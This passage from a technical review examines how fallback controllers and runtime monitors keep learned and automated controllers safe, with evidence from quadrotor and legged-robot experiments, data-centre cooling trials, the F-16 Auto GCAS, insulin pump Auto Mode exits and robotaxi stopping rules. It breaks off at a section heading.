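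A small model error can make a fallback fail even if it worked in every simulation. With a growth factor of 1.2 in both the monitor and the simulator, the scalar machine's trigger at 3.75 would work in a million simulated runs. If the real factor is 1.21, less than 1 per cent higher, one outward push from 3.75 takes the state to 5.04. The edge of the safe set is then at 4.76, so the fallback fails.

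The insulin study has the same gap. Phan and colleagues justify starting with a poor controller on the grounds that a patient's body may not match the model used in training. But a monitor that relied on that model would then be wrong about the patient too. In their simulation, only the learned controller was poor, and the monitor had a correct model with which to protect the patient and generate training examples. Retraining with a wrong model could teach the network to avoid the wrong commands. Phan and colleagues leave such differences between the model and the real system to future work.

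The other studies have versions of this problem. Zhang's trigger doesn't predict the grid's motion, but the fallback controller uses the same limits and much the same equations as the simulated grid, and the simulator also determines which calibration states count as critical. CALF-Wrapper needs no model to choose a controller, but Malaniya and colleagues trained its critic in the same simulated environments where they tested the wrapper. They name tests on physical systems as the next step. The video study comes closer to real conditions because two of its six data sets are recordings from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, though the connection was emulated.

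Simulations can test for model error if the designer gives the monitor one model and the simulated machine another. The designer could vary the difference between the models in small steps, including changes that leave the sensor readings looking normal, and report where the fallback first fails. For the scalar machine, this test would show at once that the trigger at 3.75 has no margin. The test covers only the errors the designer thinks to include, and a real machine may have others, such as a delayed sensor, a worn motor or a gust of wind.

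## Experiments on flying and ground robots

A real robot tests a fallback better than a simulation that shares the monitor's model, because the robot has model errors that nobody programmed into it. The most useful series of flights comes from the Berkeley group that developed the raised boundary of 2014 and the confidence rules of 2017. Their quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors, moved up and down in a room while motion-capture cameras measured their position. The allowed region lay between the floor and the ceiling, and the model error was any vertical acceleration that the model didn't predict.

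### 2014: contracting the safe set in flight

Akametalu and colleagues gave their quadrotor a 60-second altitude path that deliberately left the allowed range of 0.5 to 2.8 m. The path stood in for a bad learned controller because the flights were meant to test the monitor, not the learning. In the first run, the disturbance bound was wide and the same everywhere. The measurements were consistent with this bound, and the fallback controller took over whenever the vehicle reached the edge of a fairly small safe set. The software then fitted a Gaussian process to the data and computed a larger safe set.

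The larger set was too optimistic. Five seconds into the second run, the reliability margin fell below its threshold of 0.1, and the monitor shrank the safe set to the vehicle's current safety value. It shrank the set several more times, and the vehicle stayed inside. A model fitted after this run gave a safe set between the first two in size. The system therefore reached a reasonable set by overshooting and correcting itself, whereas earlier methods assumed that every new estimate would be conservative.

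In a further test, Akametalu and colleagues made the initial disturbance bound ten times smaller and flew with and without the check on the model. The new planned path stayed within the allowed region, whose lower limit was now 0.2 m, the height at which the vehicle touches the ground. Without the check, the quadrotor left its computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice in a row. With the check, the margin was negative from the start, and the monitor kept shrinking the safe set until the vehicle reached the state with the highest computed safety value. The vehicle stayed there until the software had a new model, which produced a safe set much like the first one in the earlier experiment.

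This is good evidence that the rule can help even when the theorem behind it doesn't apply, because here the bound was wrong everywhere. However, the vehicle did nothing useful while it waited. Akametalu and colleagues leave out the flight after relearning because it resembled the earlier experiment, so the published results for this test stop before the vehicle is free to move again.

### 2017: free fall, relearning and a fan

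Fisac and colleagues let an algorithm tune the gains of the altitude controller during flight. They reported three experiments with different components switched on. The fallback controller was available in every flight of both years.

| Experiment | Main controller | Check on the model | New model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, two runs | follows a set path | on | after each run | contracts the safe set in run 2 |
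| 2014, bound ten times smaller | follows a set path | on in one flight, off in the other | after the retreat, with the check on | two ground hits with the check off |
| 2017, free fall | learns from zero | off | none | tracks roughly by 60 s |
| 2017, relearning | learns from hand-tuned gains | on | during the flight | retreats, then resumes |
| 2017, fan | learns from hand-tuned gains | on in one flight, off in the other | none | repeated ground hits with the check off |

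In the first experiment, all the gains started at zero, so the quadrotor fell. At the edge of the safe set, the fallback controller applied full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor. Control then switched rapidly between the two controllers for several seconds. This slowed the learning, because the algorithm needed data on the effects of its own commands but kept receiving data on those of the fallback controller. At about 40 seconds, the learned controller made the quadrotor climb. By 60 seconds, the quadrotor was roughly following a target height that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m, and the fallback controller intervened only during steep descents.

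The flight shows that a fallback can protect a vehicle from an untrained controller. It does not test how the fallback handles uncertainty about the model, since the disturbance bound stayed fixed at ±1.5 m/s², about 15 per cent of gravity. The penalty that Akametalu and colleagues proposed for approaching the boundary might have reduced the chattering. In their simulation of a cart and pole, a learner with this penalty learned its task sooner and needed the fallback controller less often, but they did not report a flight test of the penalty.

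The second experiment enabled all the components. After 10 seconds of flight, the software fitted a model, spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe set, and replaced the old set at 12 seconds. With so little data, the disturbance bound was too narrow and the set too permissive. The measured errors soon approached the edge of the bound, confidence dropped, and the fallback controller steered the vehicle away from the floor. This happened several times, and the vehicle did not follow its target to low altitudes. A model fitted to the first 20 seconds of data then gave a safe set between the first two. The vehicle resumed tracking, and confidence never again fell far enough to trigger the fallback.

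Fisac and colleagues also compared the whole flight path with the last safe set that the software computed. The vehicle had sometimes left the cautious initial set, but it had always stayed inside the last one, even before the software computed it. This suggests that the confidence check kept the vehicle in roughly the right region while the safe set was wrong. It doesn't prove that the vehicle was never in danger, because the last set is also an estimate.

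This is the only flight in the series that shows the full cycle of falling back, relearning and returning. The return was easy because neither the vehicle nor the air in the room had changed. The system only had to correct an error it had learned from 10 seconds of data, which took another 10 seconds of data.

For the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues used a lighter quadrotor that is more sensitive to wind, with a disturbance bound of ±2 m/s². At about 45 seconds they switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upward, so its effect was strongest near the ground. The controllers for tilt and sideways position had to work harder against the airflow, which disturbed the vertical motion in a way the model didn't include. The vehicle struck the ground repeatedly with the check off, but when the check was on, the fallback controller took over near the floor and the vehicle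 stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

The software did not compute a new model in this experiment, so the flight shows retreat but not recovery. The learned controller could act again in the calmer air above, where confidence was higher, but the system could not work out whether it could fly safely near the fan. When the target path led down a second time, the vehicle retreated again. The 2017 rule should do this without a new model. The retreats kept the vehicle safe, but it never completed the low part of its task.

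### A four-legged robot that keeps learning

The Berkeley learner adjusted a few gains, whereas *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) continued training a neural network on a real four-legged robot as it walked. The robot's main controller adds the network's output to that of a fixed linear controller. Cao and colleagues first trained the network in simulation at 0.6 m/s, with random forces and delays to prepare it for the real robot, which they then commanded to walk at 0.35 m/s.

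The monitor uses a quadratic function of the state that equals 1 at the edge of the safe set. When the function reaches 0.65, the fallback controller takes over for a dwell time of ten steps. Because the function grows with the square of the distance, this threshold is about 81 per cent of the way to the edge. The fallback controller steers towards a scaled-down copy of the state in which it took over, using a physics model that the software updates with the robot's current state. If each step cuts the squared distance to this goal by a fifth, about 11 per cent of it remains after ten steps. After the ten steps, the learned controller resumes without a further test.

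Cao and colleagues compared three versions of the controller on the robot. One came unchanged from simulation, and another had trained on the robot for 20 episodes of 15 seconds without a fallback. They report that neither kept the robot safe. The version with the fallback stayed within its limits in its first episode, before the network had much time to adapt, and in the later episodes they plotted. The limits were fairly loose, since they allowed any speed from zero to 0.7 m/s.

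Cao and colleagues also switched the fallback controller off in the 20th episode, and the robot still walked safely. This is surprising because in the pendulum simulations of Phan and colleagues, controllers trained on the fallback's replacement commands failed every time when run alone. Cao and colleagues' software also records replacement commands, but their network had already trained well in simulation, each intervention supplied ten steps of recovery to learn from, and the fixed linear controller still contributed to every command. The robot result is a counterexample to the idea that such training always creates dependence on the fallback. It doesn't show which of these differences mattered, and a single 15-second episode is a short test of independence.

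The experiment also exposed a practical weakness in how the fallback controller gets its gains. It solves an optimisation problem while the learned controller is in charge, typically in 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. Cao and colleagues found that a MATLAB solver gave more reliable solutions than a Python one, but moving data in and out of MATLAB took too long, so the real robot used the Python solver. The theorem doesn't cover solver failures, because its proof assumes that the solver has found valid gains by the time the trigger fires.

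Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, argue that a fallback controller with a fixed model may fail when the ground changes, for instance to ice. Their system again updates the fallback's model while the robot runs, but they tested it only in simulation and give testing on the real robot as the next step. On rough ground, the robot reached the destination in 59.3 seconds using the fallback controller alone. With the learned controller, after 4,500 training episodes, it took 45.4 seconds and used about a quarter less energy. After 1,500 episodes, the robot had stayed upright but hit an obstacle. The safe set limited walking speed and body height, so a collision didn't count as leaving it.

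### Choosing between several ways out

In the tests described so far, the fallback did one thing, such as climbing or regaining balance, but a drone that finds its landing place occupied has to choose between responses. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a quadrotor that should land on a red box in a cluttered room. A fast detector checks the camera images for anything unusual, and a large language model then decides whether the anomaly matters. If another quadrotor is on the box, the vehicle can land elsewhere or hover in a holding zone. When the detector flagged a keyboard on the floor, the language model correctly let the landing continue.

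This second stage addresses a serious drawback of novelty detectors, which raise false alarms about things that are new but harmless, such as an unfamiliar keyboard. The fast detector's image and text processing ran at 18.8 Hz, or about 53 milliseconds per image, on a computer small enough for a drone. The language model is slower, so the vehicle must still be able to reach a recovery site when the model's answer arrives. Like the uncertainty measures in the video and power-grid studies, however, a check on the scene can miss damage to the machine itself.

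Kim and colleagues tested their library of fallback policies on a rover and a quadrotor. The rover drove between the corners of a 4 by 3 m area for three minutes while three people walked through it. Its filter simulated three seconds of driving under each of 50 policies, 48 of which drove in different directions. The quadrotor made two flights with 20 policies, one among 10 simulated moving spheres and the other among 12. Both flights reached 11 waypoints and ended in a hover. The filter took about 32 of the 50 milliseconds available per step on the onboard computer, so the method can run in real time on a small vehicle.

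These tests provide less evidence about safety. The main controllers were conventional, not learned, and Kim and colleagues report no comparison with another filter on the hardware. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover can stop within 0.16 m by braking at 2 m/s², so stopping alone would have been enough in many of the encounters. The motion-capture system also supplied the people's positions, and the software gave the quadrotor the exact positions and speeds of the virtual spheres.

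Kim and colleagues' evidence that a library of fallback policies is better than a single one comes from their simulations. In one, a robot met stretchers that filled the corridor and moved faster than it could. Their filter reached the goal in 86 of 100 runs by moving into side rooms, while the best filter with a single fallback policy reached it in 14. A variant that had the same library but always made the smallest immediate change to the main controller's command succeeded only once. It tended to carry on until no escape was left. Having more fallback policies evidently helps only if the filter starts to use them early enough.

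### An arm that is certified before it moves

*Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and Prakash, 2025) allows only stable controllers from the start, rather than falling back to a safer one. In its experiment, a robot arm hands a stationery organiser to a seated person. The learner chooses the arm's path and how its stiffness and damping change along the way. Stiffness pulls the arm back to the path like a spring, and damping slows its motion. Changing the stiffness during a movement can make the arm unstable, because a spring that stiffens while stretched gains energy.

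An existing stability theorem rules this out in free space if, at every moment and for some fixed α above zero,

damping ≥ α × inertia

rate of change of stiffness + α × rate of change of damping ≤ 2α × stiffness

Kumar and Prakash used α = 0.05. With constant damping, the stiffness can then grow by at most 10 per cent a second, so a stiffness of 200 N/m could reach about 544 N/m during a ten-second movement. Their algorithm expresses stiffness and damping in terms of other quantities, chosen so that every schedule the learner produces satisfies both conditions.

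Training took 50 updates with 12 simulated movements each. The final controller then ran on a real arm with seven joints, which passed around an obstacle and completed the handover. For comparison, Kumar and Prakash dropped the stability conditions for the part of the movement after the obstacle. The stiffness and damping then grew without limit and the arm oscillated, even though the training cost still fell, so a falling cost did not show that the controller was stable. The certified method also completed five other movements, with typical errors between 2 and 30 mm along each axis. Three of these movements would have exceeded artificially halved motor limits, but a further mechanism that scales down the gains kept the motors within those limits in all five.

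For a known movement in free space, this is simpler than a fallback because nothing has to switch. But the certificate excludes contact, and a handover ends in contact with a person, a limitation Kumar and Prakash acknowledge. The proof of their own theorem, which covers errors in the model, requires a margin so large that stiffness plus 0.05 times damping has to fall throughout the movement. The learned stiffness instead rises near the obstacle before it falls, and damping of the size they started with is far too small to make up for the rise. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to cover the schedule in the demonstration, and the arm had no monitor or fallback controller in case the model was wrong.

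### What limits these demonstrations

The number of runs is small. In the Berkeley series, five flights had the check on the model switched on, and none of them hit the ground. Even if these had been independent trials under the same conditions, five successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. The two direct comparisons are stronger evidence. If the check made no difference, the chance that the unchecked flight would crash and the checked one wouldn't, both times, is at most 1 in 16. The recorded paths also show the fallback controller taking over as the mismatch appears. Together, the comparisons and paths make it likely that the check prevented those crashes, but they don't show how often it would fail.

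Motion capture makes it much easier for the monitor to measure the model error, which requires estimating acceleration, for example from the difference between successive velocities. At the 30 Hz of the 2014 flights, if the error in measured velocity changes by 5 cm/s between readings, the estimated acceleration is off by 1.5 m/s². That is as large as the entire disturbance bound in two of the 2017 experiments. A vehicle that relies on its own sensors outdoors would have to smooth its measurements, which delays the trigger, or use a wider bound and a smaller safe set.

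The models were also much simpler than the machines. Kim and colleagues describe a quadrotor with twelve state variables, while the Berkeley models had two or three and covered only vertical flight. The fan experiment is encouraging because the check detected a disturbance caused by sideways motion, which the model left out. But the safe set did not limit sideways motion, so the proof did not rule out the vehicle drifting into a wall.

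The fan stood on the floor, so its effect faded as the vehicle climbed, and the fallback controller made the vehicle climb anyway. A disturbance that grew stronger in the middle of the room would have been a harder test, because the fallback controller would have steered the vehicle into it. Researchers could place the fan at random and repeat the flight many times. They could also weaken the monitor until it fails, as Jäger and colleagues did with their delivery robot by shortening the trigger's look-ahead.

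The return to the learned controller has been tested least on hardware. The four-legged robot returned control after a fixed number of steps, and the one Berkeley flight that regained its lost altitude did so while the airflow stayed the same. A simple next experiment would be to switch the fan off again, which would show how long the system keeps the vehicle away from air that has become safe, and whether old measurements taken in the wind cause errors in the new model.

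## Records from cooling plants, aircraft and insulin pumps

The robot experiments lasted seconds or minutes, while cooling plants, fighter aircraft and insulin pumps have relied on fallbacks for months or years. Their records cover far more handovers, and some show what people do when a system keeps handing control back to them. But only the cooling plants have a controller that learned its decisions from data. In the F-16, the fallback overrides a human pilot, and in the insulin pump it replaces an algorithm that adjusts itself to each user. The aircraft and pump records can show how well the trigger, the fallback and the return of control work in daily use, but not how often a neural network would need them.

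### Cooling plants

A large cooling plant chills water and pumps it around a site. Hand-written rules usually determine which machines run and at what temperatures. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controls these settings in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the action that should use the least energy within the safety constraints. An earlier version only advised the operators, who found its recommendations too laborious to carry out by hand.

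The software estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence. It checks the rest against the operators' constraints, and the data centre's local control system checks the chosen action again before carrying it out. If the learned controller still breaks a constraint, the plant automatically switches to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. Operators can also switch back to the old rules at any time, and the software smooths the transfer to avoid sudden changes. Gamble and Gao don't say how often the learned controller was replaced, how it regains control, or how much confidence an action needs.

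Google reports that cooling efficiency was 12 per cent better than its historical level at launch and about 30 per cent better nine months later, and attributes the further gain to additional data. Its measure, energy per unit of cooling, allows for changes in demand, but a comparison with the past can't fully separate the effect of learning from changes in weather or equipment. Google kept the controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

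Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give much more detail about a similar controller. DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building-control company, tested it on a university campus and in a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Ten neural networks predict energy use and 24 quantities that have limits, such as water temperatures. If μ is the average prediction for one of these quantities, σ the standard deviation between the networks and u the upper limit, an action passes only if

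μ + σ ≤ u

Suppose the limit on a water temperature is 45°F. An action with a predicted temperature of 44.2°F passes if σ is 0.5 and fails if σ is 1.0. If the errors were normally distributed and σ were accurate, an action that only just passed would break the limit about 16 per cent of the time. Small violations of these limits were acceptable, but the 59 constraints on the actions themselves, such as the range of a temperature setting, had to hold every time. The software could guarantee them because checking them required no prediction.

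This design removes individual actions that are too uncertain but leaves the learned controller in charge, a milder response than a Simplex switch. From the remaining actions, the controller usually selects for low predicted energy use and low uncertainty (σ). In 5 per cent of its decisions it selects for high σ instead, to test actions it has little data on. If no actions remain, the plant's rule-based controller takes over.

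The rule-based controller also took over if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if staff at any of the companies were uncomfortable with its recommendations. The learned controller could start only after an operator flipped a switch, and Trane had to flip it again after a manual shutdown. Luo and colleagues don't say whether the switch also had to be flipped again after an automatic handover.

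Some handovers happened because combinations of limits left the learned controller no permitted action, not because of any danger. Facility managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly. Several times, the team found that the trusted rule-based controller had taken actions that the learned controller's constraints forbade, so the engineers worked with Trane to relax those constraints.

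Hand-written rules, rather than the neural networks, chose the number of chillers to run throughout the trials. To protect the chillers, the plant could not turn them on and off more than once every two hours, a dwell time for equipment. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so their output could not show whether one fewer chiller would be enough for the next two hours.

The trials also show why data from a fallback controller can be poor evidence about a learned one. The rule-based controller had left months of records but had made many of the same choices throughout. Networks trained on these records often made predictions from the state of the plant alone, without using the actions, and still had a low average error. Disagreement between networks may not reveal this fault, because ten networks that all leave out the action can make similar predictions. Luo and colleagues detected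 it by changing one action at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers expected. They eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, though they had about ten times as much from the rule-based one.

A change in the plant can make a learned setting wrong. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, which determined whether the water met its 45°F limit. The learned controller had learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which still delivered water at 45°F. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F. The team retrained the networks daily, but with only about 300 new samples a day, the networks might take a while to adjust.

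Luo and colleagues measured the savings by alternating the two controllers daily for three months at each site and comparing hours with similar weather and cooling demand. This gives stronger evidence than a comparison with past performance. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use complex, and it stayed within the limits about as often as the rule-based one. They left out the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's result. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes the hours in which a switch is most likely to cause problems.

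When the learned controller saves 13 per cent, each hour of unnecessary fallback uses about 15 per cent more energy than the learned controller would have. If the rules ran the plant a tenth of the time, the overall saving would fall from 13 to 11.7 per cent. False alarms therefore waste little energy here, and a sensitive trigger with a manual return to the learned controller is a reasonable choice.

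*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from the two buildings as live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count the Google data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm similar to the one in the data centres. Whether the systems count as reinforcement learning matters little for the fallback, since both act on learned predictions that can be wrong.

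### Aircraft

In the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the main controller is a human pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with Lockheed Martin. According to AFRL, it uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain around the aircraft's projected path, and starts a recovery at the last instant. The recovery is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up.

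The system returns control to the pilot once the flight path clears the terrain. It does not check the pilot's state, so the pilot may still be unconscious. If the aircraft then heads for the ground again, the system has to act again.

The height needed for the pull-up determines the edge of the safe set. For an aircraft diving at an angle γ with constant speed v, a pull of n times gravity uses up a height of

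(v²/g) × ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

At 200 m/s and n = 5, the aircraft loses about 134 m of height pulling out of a 30-degree dive and 480 m pulling out of a 60-degree dive. In the steeper dive, it loses another 173 m for every second it spends rolling upright first. An error in the map or in the aircraft's position reduces any margin the designer has added.

Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main combat organisation, states that the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled up too early would disrupt their missions and give them a reason to switch it off. Activating at the last instant avoids this but leaves only a small margin for error. This approach suits the F-16 because engineers know the aircraft's dynamics well and the terrain doesn't move.

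AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's undated web page *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16. The number of people saved has already passed that forecast. The system has also been on the F-35 since 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows a technician servicing F-16 components in March 2026.

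A single incident can be convincing evidence that a fallback prevented a crash. Thuloweit, in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness under high acceleration and returned home because Auto GCAS carried out the recovery. An unconscious pilot can't correct the flight path, so it is fairly clear that the aircraft would have crashed without the fallback.

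The overall success rate is harder to establish. AFRL attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and claims the system can prevent 98 per cent of them. A count of saves can't confirm the 98 per cent figure without a count of failures. Even 12 saves with no failures would be consistent with a success rate as low as 78 per cent. The count also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups, so it doesn't show how often the system breaks its rule against them.

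The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for flight tests, is closer to the Simplex design. It can fly under experimental software, including learned agents such as neural networks, and the crew can disengage that software and return to trusted flight controls. But it is a test aircraft with trained pilots watching for trouble, so its flights are more like the robot experiments than everyday service. The pilots' judgement may contribute as much to a safe flight as any automatic trigger. To assess the trigger alone, researchers would need to know who or what disengaged the software, how often and why.

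### Insulin pumps

The MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that US regulators approved in 2016, shows what can happen when a fallback acts too often. In Auto Mode, the pump adjusts its background supply of insulin using readings from a glucose sensor, but users still have to enter the carbohydrates they eat. Its algorithm adapts to each user from records of glucose and insulin use, though it has no neural network, unlike the simulated insulin controller of Phan and colleagues.

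The fallback has two stages. When the pump's data may be unreliable, for instance because the user has missed a sensor calibration, the pump delivers insulin at a cautious rate for a limited time. The manufacturer, Medtronic, calls this Safe Basal. If the problem persists, the pump exits to Manual Mode and delivers insulin at preset rates. To restore Auto Mode, the user often has to prick a finger, measure their blood glucose and enter the result.

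This return condition is sound in principle because the blood test gives fresh evidence that doesn't depend on the doubtful sensor, which a fixed waiting time can't. But the user has to do the test each time.

Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 for about three months. Auto Mode ended 5.8 times a week on average, mostly after prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration. The children wore the sensor for a median of 21.8 hours a day and used Auto Mode for a median of 19.3. The 2.5-hour difference suggests about three hours outside Auto Mode per exit, though the difference between two medians is only a rough guide.

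Glucose control was better with Auto Mode available. The children's readings were between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L) 56.2 per cent of the time in the two weeks before the study phase and 65.0 per cent during it. The time at or below 70 mg/dL fell from 4.7 to 3.0 per cent. If the children did as well outside Auto Mode during the study phase as they had before it, the 4.7 hours a day they spent outside it reduced their time in the target range by about half an hour a day. Part of that reduction was unavoidable, since Auto Mode can't work without a sensor. The study had no control group, so training and closer attention may explain some of the improvement.

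Nobody withdrew during the study phase, but many users in ordinary clinics stopped using Auto Mode. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 people aged 9 to 61. At least 22 had stopped using Auto Mode by three months, and 26 were not using it at one year. The reason was sensor problems for 16 of these 26, fear of low blood sugar for three, and trouble getting supplies for another three.

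*Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real‐world* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) found that use of Auto Mode declined among 92 children and young adults, even though more time in that mode was associated with better long-term blood sugar. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports that 21 of the 28 who gave up Auto Mode also stopped wearing the sensor. Berget later reported that 49 per cent had given up Auto Mode within a year. Many of those who gave up this demanding automatic system therefore had less monitoring as well as less automation.

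They may simply have disliked wearing a sensor, but *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* offers some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. Its 71 children used the sensor about as much after six months as before they started, but they spent less time in Auto Mode. Nobody dropped out in *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, where the clinic selected its patients and introduced the system in stages, starting with a week of using only the sensor. Preparation may therefore make the workload tolerable, though the study can't separate the effect of preparation from that of selection.

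| Study | Users | Time in Auto Mode | Gave up Auto Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forlenza and colleagues | 105 children | median 81% over three months | no withdrawals in the study phase |
| Lal and colleagues | 79 aged 9 to 61 | not given as a share of time | 33% at one year |
| Berget and colleagues | 92 children and young adults | 65.5% in month 1, 51.2% in month 6 | 30% within six months |
| *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* | 71 children | 78% after four weeks, 63% after six months | 14% in total |
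| *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* | children and adolescents | 85.6% at one year | none |

*Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experience, lists sensor errors, the work of calibration and finger pricks, and too many alarms as the main reasons for giving up the 670G. All of these relate to the fallback or the work of avoiding it. A designer who counts only what happens while the pump is in use would miss the largest loss, which comes from people who stop using it. If a third of users give up a controller, its average benefit across everyone who started using it falls by about a third.

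The 670G's designers assumed that manual dosing was the safe option. An expert quoted in The Hospitalist said regulators originally saw frequent exits from automatic dosing as a safety feature because they considered standard treatment safe. They later recognised that automatic dosing was generally safer and allowed newer pumps to have fewer exit rules. Manual Mode lacked the kind of safety proof that Simplex requires, and it depended on a person who might be asleep, at school or tired of alarms.

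Medtronic's next system had far fewer exits from automatic mode. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports 1.2 exits a week among adolescents and adults, who spent more than 94 per cent of the time in that mode. Safe Basal still ran out 0.3 times a week because of a missing calibration and 0.2 times because a sensor had expired. About a quarter of all exits happened overnight. The participants were older than the children in the study by Forlenza and colleagues, so the new design may not account for the whole difference.

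The trial recorded no case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, in more than 20,229 days of use. That is still consistent with a true rate of about five cases a year among 100 users. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, another review, reports that users of this system and several competing ones spend a median of over 80 per cent of their time in automatic mode. Reducing exits from this mode therefore seems to have made automatic dosing much easier to live with, without an obvious loss of safety.

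### Missing comparisons and selective publication

A record of handovers rarely shows what would have happened without them. The children's pumps left Auto Mode nearly 9,000 times during the study phase, based on figures from Forlenza and colleagues, and no child had severe low blood sugar. The exits may have prevented several emergencies or none. Once the rules take over in a cooling plant, nobody can observe how the learned controller would have affected the water temperature in the next hour. Auto GCAS is a partial exception because investigators can project the flight path of an aircraft whose pilot is unconscious.

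Most of the favourable figures also come from organisations with an interest in them. Google, DeepMind and Trane employees wrote the cooling reports, Medtronic employees co-wrote the report on the children's trial, and the developers of Auto GCAS supplied the counts of aircraft saved. The figures may well be accurate, but these organisations choose which sites, periods and events to describe. The insulin pump shows how much this can matter. The trial required parental supervision and had no dropouts in three months, while ordinary clinics reported that up to half of their young users gave up within a year.

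Averages from current users have a similar bias, since people who stop using a pump may no longer contribute data. The average share of time a pump spends in automatic mode could therefore be high partly because its least satisfied users have stopped using it.

Operators could learn more by recording the cause and length of every handover, including unnecessary ones. Where a mistake would do little harm, they could also test the trigger. Operators of a cooling plant could ignore a random half of its mildest alarms, with the hard limits still in force, and count how often the learned controller goes on to break a constraint. This would measure the false alarm rate, which no published cooling record contains. Ignoring a real alarm on an aircraft or an insulin pump is too dangerous, so designers have to estimate the rate from simulations and close study of individual cases.

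## Records from driverless cars, where the fallback is to stop

Driverless taxis in San Francisco have shown two ways in which stopping can fail as a fallback. The proofs assume that the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from any state in the safe set. This seems hardly worth testing for a car that only has to brake, because a car, unlike an F-16 in flight, can stop almost anywhere and can't run anyone over while it is stationary. In October 2023, however, a Cruise car that had stopped after a collision moved off again to pull over and dragged a pedestrian along the road. In December 2025, Waymo cars stopped during a power cut and added to the gridlock.

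### What counts as a safe stop

*J3016* (2021), SAE International's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The goal of a vehicle's fallback is to reach this state. At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis limited to certain areas or conditions, the automated system must be able to do so without human help. It may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lane first or return to a depot.

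The system can also ask for remote assistance, which SAE International defines as information or advice from a person elsewhere that helps the vehicle continue its trip. The vehicle still does all the driving. If it waits for the answer before moving, the answer is its return condition.

Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" need not have the lowest risk available, and that the standard excludes safety from its scope. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022), also sees the definition as circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever stop the system can manage, a system that can only stop in its lane always achieves it.

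Smith would separate the attainable condition from the expected one. If a car's driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may again be the best the system can do. But the car could still mechanically reach the shoulder, so Smith counts this as a failure of the automated system. Under his proposal, leaving out a backup sensor would not lower the requirement for the fallback.

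In other standards, too, the right way to stop depends on the situation. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, suggests that a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway should stop on the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) should stop immediately. ISO (2024) has published a standard on minimal-risk manoeuvres and their testing. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) gives the industry shared terms for stopped vehicles, which make incidents easier to compare. However, a car that meets the definition in *J3016* can still block an ambulance.

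Cruise had a graded set of fallbacks. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) released after its crash lists five levels of failure.

| Level | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | something minor that creates no hazard | carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | part of a safety system, within tolerance | finishes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, then returns for repair |
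| 3 | enough to put its driving ability at risk | pulls over and parks |
| 4 | part of the main driving system | slows gradually while steering out of places such as intersections |
| 5 | the whole main driving system | stops quickly in its lane |

At levels 3 to 5, staff collect the car for repair, so it doesn't resume driving by itself. The fallback also becomes simpler as the car loses more abilities. Stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes, but pulling over also requires steering, a correct map and reliable information about the car's surroundings. After a collision, that information may be wrong even if every component works.

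### A pullover chosen on a wrong estimate

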